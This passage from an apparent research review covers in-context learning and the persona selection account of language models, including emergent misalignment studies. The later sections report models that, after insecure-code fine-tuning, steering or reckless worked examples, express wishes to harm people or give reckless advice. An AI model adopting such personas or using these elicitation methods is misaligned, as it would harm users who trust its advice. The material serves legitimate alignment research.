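or 64% for 50 words and 50 draws. Llama's accuracy did not follow this curve. It rose slowly at first and then much faster. That rules out perfect copying from a single occurrence, but a model that copies more reliably after several repetitions might show a similar pattern. The map-like states could also have a simple cause. If attention heads merely added the previous word's code to each word, neighbours would become more alike.

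*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such a map for something else. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did poorly, reaching about 40% on the four-by-four grid and less on most other layouts. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could often learn the rule if they had the map in plain text.

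The models predicted even the next step badly when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, though they did well when the walk was part of their own reply. Their internal states represented the map about equally clearly in both cases. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned representations are largely "inert".

They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. These systems date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may score differently.

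Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models can make more use of the map if the prompt first shows how to solve similar problems. Each demonstration was a complete problem with its own walk, rule examples and answer, but it assigned the words to different squares. In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose on all five layouts as the number of demonstrations grew from zero to 32. Demonstrations also helped when their layout differed from that of the final problem.

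A simple decoder could recover which words were neighbours about equally well with or without the demonstrations, but the demonstrations moved the map to a part of the activation space nearly at right angles to the one it had occupied. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the model's states and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations, so the model was relying on the map more. The researchers note that this accounts for only part of the improvement, since models also learned shortcuts such as ruling out candidate answers.

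In this task, the model seems to both learn and select. It builds the map from the walk, because the words were arranged at random. Demonstrations about other maps contain no information about where the words are on this one, but they can lead the model to select a way of using the map.

### The reply from the selection side

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that when a model appears to succeed on a new task, it is relying on the kinds of function it was trained on. They trained separate GPT-2 networks on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each network on the other two families. With enough examples, each network performed about as well as a model from its own training family fitted to the new data. For example, the network trained on linear functions treated quadratic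 data as if it were linear. The networks trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a peak in error at 20 examples, as linear regression is known to have when the number of examples equals the number of input variables.

When Wang and colleagues trained one network on all three families, it did about as well on unfamiliar functions as whichever single-family network did best on them. They call this algorithm selection. However, the network still has to work out the numbers that define the function from the prompt. Fitting a straight line by least squares also fails on a curve, but the method calculates its line from the data rather than selecting it from a stored list. The experiment shows that the network's learning procedures have limits, as Yadlowsky and colleagues had found with lines and sinusoids.

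Wang and colleagues also dispute that using labels such as "foo" and "bar" counts as learning a task. They think the model classifies the review, finds an example of the same class and copies its label. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced works in much the same way, and only the link between label and class came from the prompt there. To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues trained networks to compute a linear function and then apply an arbitrary code to the result. Networks that had seen more codes in training were better at using new ones. But when the underlying function became quadratic, more codes in training did not help.

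Llama-3-8B failed more clearly on a task in which each input was a random word and the label was one of ten, chosen by a random linear function of the word's embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers that represents it in the model. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It was much higher when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs, so that the model could copy. A GPT-2 model trained specifically on such problems solved them, so a network can learn to do this. But the prompts given to Llama contained at most about 1,000 examples, too few to determine much of a function of 4,096 numbers. The result is good evidence that Llama has no ready procedure for this kind of rule, but weaker evidence about simpler rules.

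Training can also widen the range of functions that a network learns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies regression tasks that correspond to points on a sphere, and varies the number of training tasks and how widely they are spread. It reports that some networks fit their training tasks but fail on any new one, while others handle new tasks only from the region that the training tasks came from. With enough tasks and a wide enough spread, networks also generalise to tasks almost on the opposite side of the sphere and to tasks on spheres of other sizes. This fits Kwon's theory about the space that training tasks span. Experiments with GPT-2 networks also support that theory.

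These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because every point on the sphere is still a linear function. A network can generalise far beyond the functions it saw within one family and still fail on another. This makes the question harder to answer for language models, because nobody knows which families their training text contains.

### Measuring how much a model works out

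Selecting a stored program should require less information from the prompt than building a new one. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, used this difference to look for new computation inside a network. Their main test uses probabilistic automata, small machines that move at random between states along arrows and emit the symbol on each arrow. An automaton with *n* states, *m* arrows and *v* symbols chosen from a vocabulary of *V* takes

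log₂ C(*V*, *v*) + *m*(2 log₂ *n* + log₂ *v*)

bits to describe, where C(*V*, *v*) is the number of ways to choose the symbols. With 8 states, 16 arrows and 4 symbols out of 8, that is about 134 bits. Picking one of 128 stored automata takes only 7.

The error in predicting the next symbol is a poor guide to this difference. Random symbols produce a large error although there is nothing to work out. Herrmann and colleagues therefore add a layer in the middle of the network that compresses the hidden state *h*_t at each position into a code *z*_t, and also predicts that code from the earlier ones. Their measure, the PHi loss (for "prediction of hidden states"), is

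KL(*q*(*z*_t | *h*_t) ‖ *p*(*z*_t | *z*_1, …, *z*_{t−1})),

where *q* is the distribution of the code given the current state and *p* is the prediction. It is large when the state contains information that the earlier codes did not predict. Training penalises this quantity along with errors on the next symbol, which discourages the code from carrying information that later predictions don't need.

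Researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM on memorised sequences, a fixed set of automata, new automata and random symbols. Only the new automata gave a high PHi loss. The loss thus distinguished inferring an unfamiliar automaton from identifying a memorised one, even though automata generated both kinds of sequence. Among new automata, the loss also rose with the length of the automaton's description. The correlation was 0.37 after adjusting for the error in predicting symbols, so description length accounted for about 14% of the remaining variation in the loss.

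Results from a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters were similar but less clear. Recent literature and unpublished code had a higher PHi loss than memorised software licences, multiplication tables or shuffled words, provided that the extra layer was in the right part of the network. For maths problems, the correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was only 0.079.

Copying is a more serious problem because it raises the loss even when there is no rule to infer. When a random sequence repeats, the network has to carry the first copy forward to predict the second. A prompt with arbitrary labels could therefore score high just because the model has to remember them. A low score in a well-trained measuring layer is probably better evidence that the model is retrieving a stored behaviour than a high score is that it has formed a new program.

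### Why novelty is hard to prove

To show that a language model has learned a task from examples, a researcher first has to rule out that the task was in its training data. Searching that data for the test items is not enough. Wang and colleagues point out that Kossen and colleagues had models identify the writers of private messages. The messages were not in the training data, but recognising an author by style is a familiar task.

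Choosing a task at random gives more convincing evidence that it is not stored than searching for it does. There are about 2.6 trillion ways to arrange 16 words on a four-by-four grid, not counting rotations and reflections. A model that can use an arrangement drawn at random cannot have a separate stored program for each one. But it could still use a stored routine that builds and reads any such grid, or combine smaller routines.

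Composition is especially hard to exclude because small enough parts can make up almost anything. For example, any rule about a fixed set of yes-or-no properties can be built from "and" and "not". If "and" and "not" are treated as stored programs, no experiment with such rules could count against the composition account. To make the account testable, researchers have to name the parts in advance and measure how well the model performs each one separately.

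A model can also fail when the parts of a task are familiar. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B examples in which the answer was the correct word spelled backwards, such as a country followed by its capital in reverse. The model more often reversed the word in the query. It may have been biased towards the simpler task, as they suggest, or it may be poor at spelling a word backwards when that word is not in the prompt.

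Failure is ambiguous too, as it is in tests without demonstrations. A model that fails with one set of demonstrations may do better with another. The open models that Lepori and colleagues tested could hardly use the maps they had formed, and a few demonstrations that kept every word on the same square did not help. When Matsutani and colleagues moved the words to different squares in each demonstration, accuracy rose in every model they tested.

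## Whether examples select characters and dispositions

Most of the tasks so far, such as naming the capital of Peru or classifying the sentiment of a review, have right answers. Examples can also change how cautious a model's advice is or which opinions it expresses. If the weights store characters as well as tasks, a few samples of someone's behaviour could lead the model to adopt a whole character, including traits the samples do not show.

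One reason to expect a model to store characters is that predicting text often means predicting people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model can only continue the story well if it keeps track of what each of them wants. On this view, which several earlier writers put forward, a language model is a simulator that can play many characters, or personas.

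Examples in the prompt can determine which character a model plays. In a 2021 study that Marks and colleagues cite, Askell and colleagues put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. These examples alone turned a model trained only to predict text into a rudimentary assistant.

### The persona selection model

Today's assistants also go through post-training, which changes the weights. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, drawing on personas the model could already simulate. In their Bayesian account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example, an input paired with a reply, raises the probability of the personas that would have replied that way. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation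 can narrow it further.

The account allows that a model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and that the Assistant may behave differently across contexts. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account does not predict how coherent a fine-tuned persona will be, or whether that persona fully explains the model's behaviour.

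Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning with surprising side effects. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Models trained to write code with security holes have expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who shows the trained behaviour is more likely to show the other behaviour too. This also explains why the broad misalignment does not appear when users in the training data ask for insecure code, since writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

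These are explanations after the fact, and the account might have fitted other outcomes too. Most real insecure code presumably comes from careless programmers. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a careless one to write each training example. One example raises the probability that the programmer is malicious to 17%, and two raise it to 80%. But if a careless programmer were just as likely to write such code, no number of examples would raise the probability. Without an estimate of this ratio, the account does not predict how much misalignment insecure code will cause. The bird names are better evidence, since it is hard to think of another link between them and the number of states.

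Experiments on model internals provide more direct support. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o by Miles Wang and colleagues, who found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a causal test on Qwen2.5-14B, using a small set of activation directions identified before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%.

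*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that such directions are "gateway features", which open up a wide range of computations already in the weights. This applies the selection account to conduct. The results on Qwen fit the proposal, since a single intervention brings out behaviour that the model had not learned from harmful fine-tuning, but they do not show which computations the intervention opens up.

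Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network could have its own aims and only act the part. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character as a program and has no aims. A third possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. It could, for instance, always pick the persona that keeps the user talking, even if no persona had that aim.

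One of their experiments shows why the question is hard to settle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one case, it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The version of the model without post-training usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations favour any of the three views much.

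They also warn that current tools may be better at interpreting features left over from pretraining than features created by post-training. If so, the internal evidence would make the account look more complete than it is. They expect that much heavier post-training would give models more opportunity to develop behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, though they had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025.

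### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, not examples in a prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the same internal directions, called persona vectors, are involved when training changes a model's character and when a prompt does. Marks and colleagues see this as a link between the two, though fine-tuning seems to have additional effects.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared fine-tuning a model on harmful data with prompting it to play an evil persona, using questions from real conversations with chatbots. They measured how far each question was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of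 model and dataset. They found no such trend with the evil persona prompt, and concluded that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil character.

They also found no single direction for misalignment. In one Olmo model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code produced nearly unrelated ones (−0.04). If fine-tuning selects a stored character, it does not seem to select the same one for every dataset.

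Harmful fine-tuning may also damage the characters stored in a model's weights. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, more so after training on insecure code. A prompt cannot do lasting damage of this kind because it leaves the weights unchanged.

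Prompts can also affect what fine-tuning does. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that used prefixes to evoke different personas. When the researchers first moved a prefix's persona closer to the model's default one, later training under that prefix affected the model's behaviour more widely. Fine-tuning results can thus depend on the persona the prompt had already selected, which makes it even harder to use them to draw conclusions about examples alone.

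### How many examples it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the effect of examples in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each built around one persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would make a particular statement. Llama-3.1-8B answered after seeing up to 128 example questions with the persona's answers. The persona would answer "no" to half the questions, so the model could not match it by repeating one word.

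They combined the examples with steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, much as in function-vector experiments. The vector was the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of answers. They added *m* times this vector at one layer, where a negative *m* pushes the model away from the persona.

In their account, examples provide evidence for the persona, while steering changes its prior probability. The two effects add up:

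log-odds = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*),

where *N* is the number of examples. The constant *b* gives the log-odds of the persona with no examples and no steering, and is negative for a persona that the model normally avoids. The constants *a* and *γ* set the strength of steering and of the examples. If *α* were zero, every example would count equally, as independent evidence should. A positive *α* makes each further example count for less, which fits earlier measurements of how predictions improve with longer prompts.

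The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so it passes 50% when the log-odds reach zero. This happens at

*N*\* = [−(*a* · *m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

Suppose *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.3. Without steering, the switch comes at 6^(1/0.7), or about 13 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the switch comes at 4^(1/0.7), or about 7. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer in both cases.

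| Number of examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 15% | 57% |
| 16 | 72% | 95% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Without steering, most of the change in behaviour happens between 8 and 32 examples, even though the evidence accumulates smoothly and at a slowing rate. A sudden change in a model's behaviour is therefore not a sign that it has switched between separate programs.

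The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas, with the model's probabilities at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit. They did not test the formula on new personas this way. The fit was about as good for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. It was also good for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to match the persona.

The formula describes average behaviour over 100 random prompts for each setting, and individual prompts may deviate from it. It also allows only two possibilities, the persona and its absence. Very strong steering moved answers towards an even split between yes and no instead of towards the persona. Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

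A good fit is also weak evidence for stored characters, because the same formula predicted how the model learned flipped sentiment labels, a task with no character to select, with a correlation of 0.96. The formula seems to describe how examples overcome a default, whatever behaviour the examples show. The test questions also came from the same set as the examples, so a model could do well by working out what kind of statement to agree with, without taking on any other trait of a psychopath or a nihilist.

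It is also unclear whether examples and steering act on the same internal signal. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. When they adjusted the vectors to the same length, the new ones had a weaker effect than the original, and they could not explain why. If examples simply pushed the model further in the steering direction, the new vectors should have worked at least as well.

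### Narrow examples and unrelated questions

If examples select a stored character, that character should also affect the model's answers on subjects the examples do not mention. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that Afonin and colleagues explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

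Such prompts expose the model to harmful text and also present that text as a series of replies for the model to continue. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues separated the two by showing Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight answers either as worked examples or as excerpts from documents. The answers, worded identically in both formats, contained reckless advice on either finance or extreme sports. The model then answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated each reply for alignment and coherence. Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten different sets of answers for each subject.

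With financial advice, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after worked examples and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Calculated from the unrounded rates, the differences were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points. On the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, health, crime or vulnerable people, the differences were almost as large, at 27.4 and 30.0 points. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each reply found similar differences.

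In another experiment, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in several ways to find out which features of the examples mattered.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, marked as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Record of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
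| Record of an assistant's replies, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself, so the model was not simply imitating a format. The advice also had to be harmful. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with sound advice of about the same length, the request to continue produced no misaligned replies.

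The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the text is presented. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that training on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. In both cases, the harmful text had a broad effect mainly when it appeared as the behaviour of someone answering requests.

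Only Gemini showed a large effect from worked examples. In Grok 4.1, the difference between examples and documents was 10.9 points for financial advice. Kimi K2.5 showed a small difference with false factual claims and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 replies from each model per condition. A model that gives a misaligned reply 5% of the time would have about a 19% chance of giving none in 32. The results therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's in these three models, but not a small one. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

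### A character or a pattern

Gemini may have inferred a reckless or malicious character from the examples, or it may have followed a simpler rule, such as "answer every question with reckless advice". One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini's advice after the worked examples was to cut off all contact with friends and family back home, while its advice after the documents was to learn some of the language and get to know people. The reckless reply fits such a character, but it also fits the simpler rule, because the examples contained the same sort of advice on other subjects.

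Telling these apart would require examples that show one trait and questions about a different trait, where only knowledge of people connects the two. The archaic bird names meet this condition for fine-tuning. The closest case for prompts is Liu and colleagues' questions about wishes, philosophy and creative writing. But a rating for overall alignment does not show whether the replies reflected a consistent character or were merely extreme.

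There is better evidence that the examples did not have to teach the model how to behave badly. When the prompt described a misaligned persona and gave no examples, Gemini gave misaligned replies 68.8% of the time with the financial version and 42.2% with the sports version. This supports the selection account's claim that the behaviour was already stored in the weights, though the description and the examples may produce it through different mechanisms.

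Another experiment presented the harmful answers either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool, and ended both versions with a request to continue in the same way. If a model infers a character from the examples, its own past replies should be much stronger evidence than a tool's output. Grok's results fit this prediction. With financial advice, it gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time when the answers appeared as its own and 1.0% when they appeared as tool output. Gemini's rates differed much less, at 52.4% and 44.8%. In Gemini, where the effect is strongest, continuing a pattern on request explains the result at least as well as a change of character. Liu and colleagues add that plain instruction-following predicts misaligned replies when the pattern is harmful and none when it is safe, which is what they found.

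The effect of adding examples does not fit the belief formula either. Under the formula, more examples of a persona can only make it more likely. But with one set of financial advice, Gemini's rate of misaligned replies was about 40% after two, four or eight examples, 9.4% after 32 and 7.8% after 64. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, so the model may have been moving towards a third behaviour, which the formula leaves out because it covers only two. Since these prompts all came from one set, the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also be responsible.

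Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal signal in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They found a direction that was active when harmful content and a request to continue occurred together. If this direction carried a stored persona, reducing it should have made the model behave better. Reducing it lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, depending on the strength of the intervention, but intervening on random directions had effects of a similar size. Increasing the direction they had found did not cause misalignment. Liu and colleagues therefore found no counterpart to the directions that controlled misalignment in the fine-tuned Qwen model, and they treat their direction only as a correlate of the behaviour.
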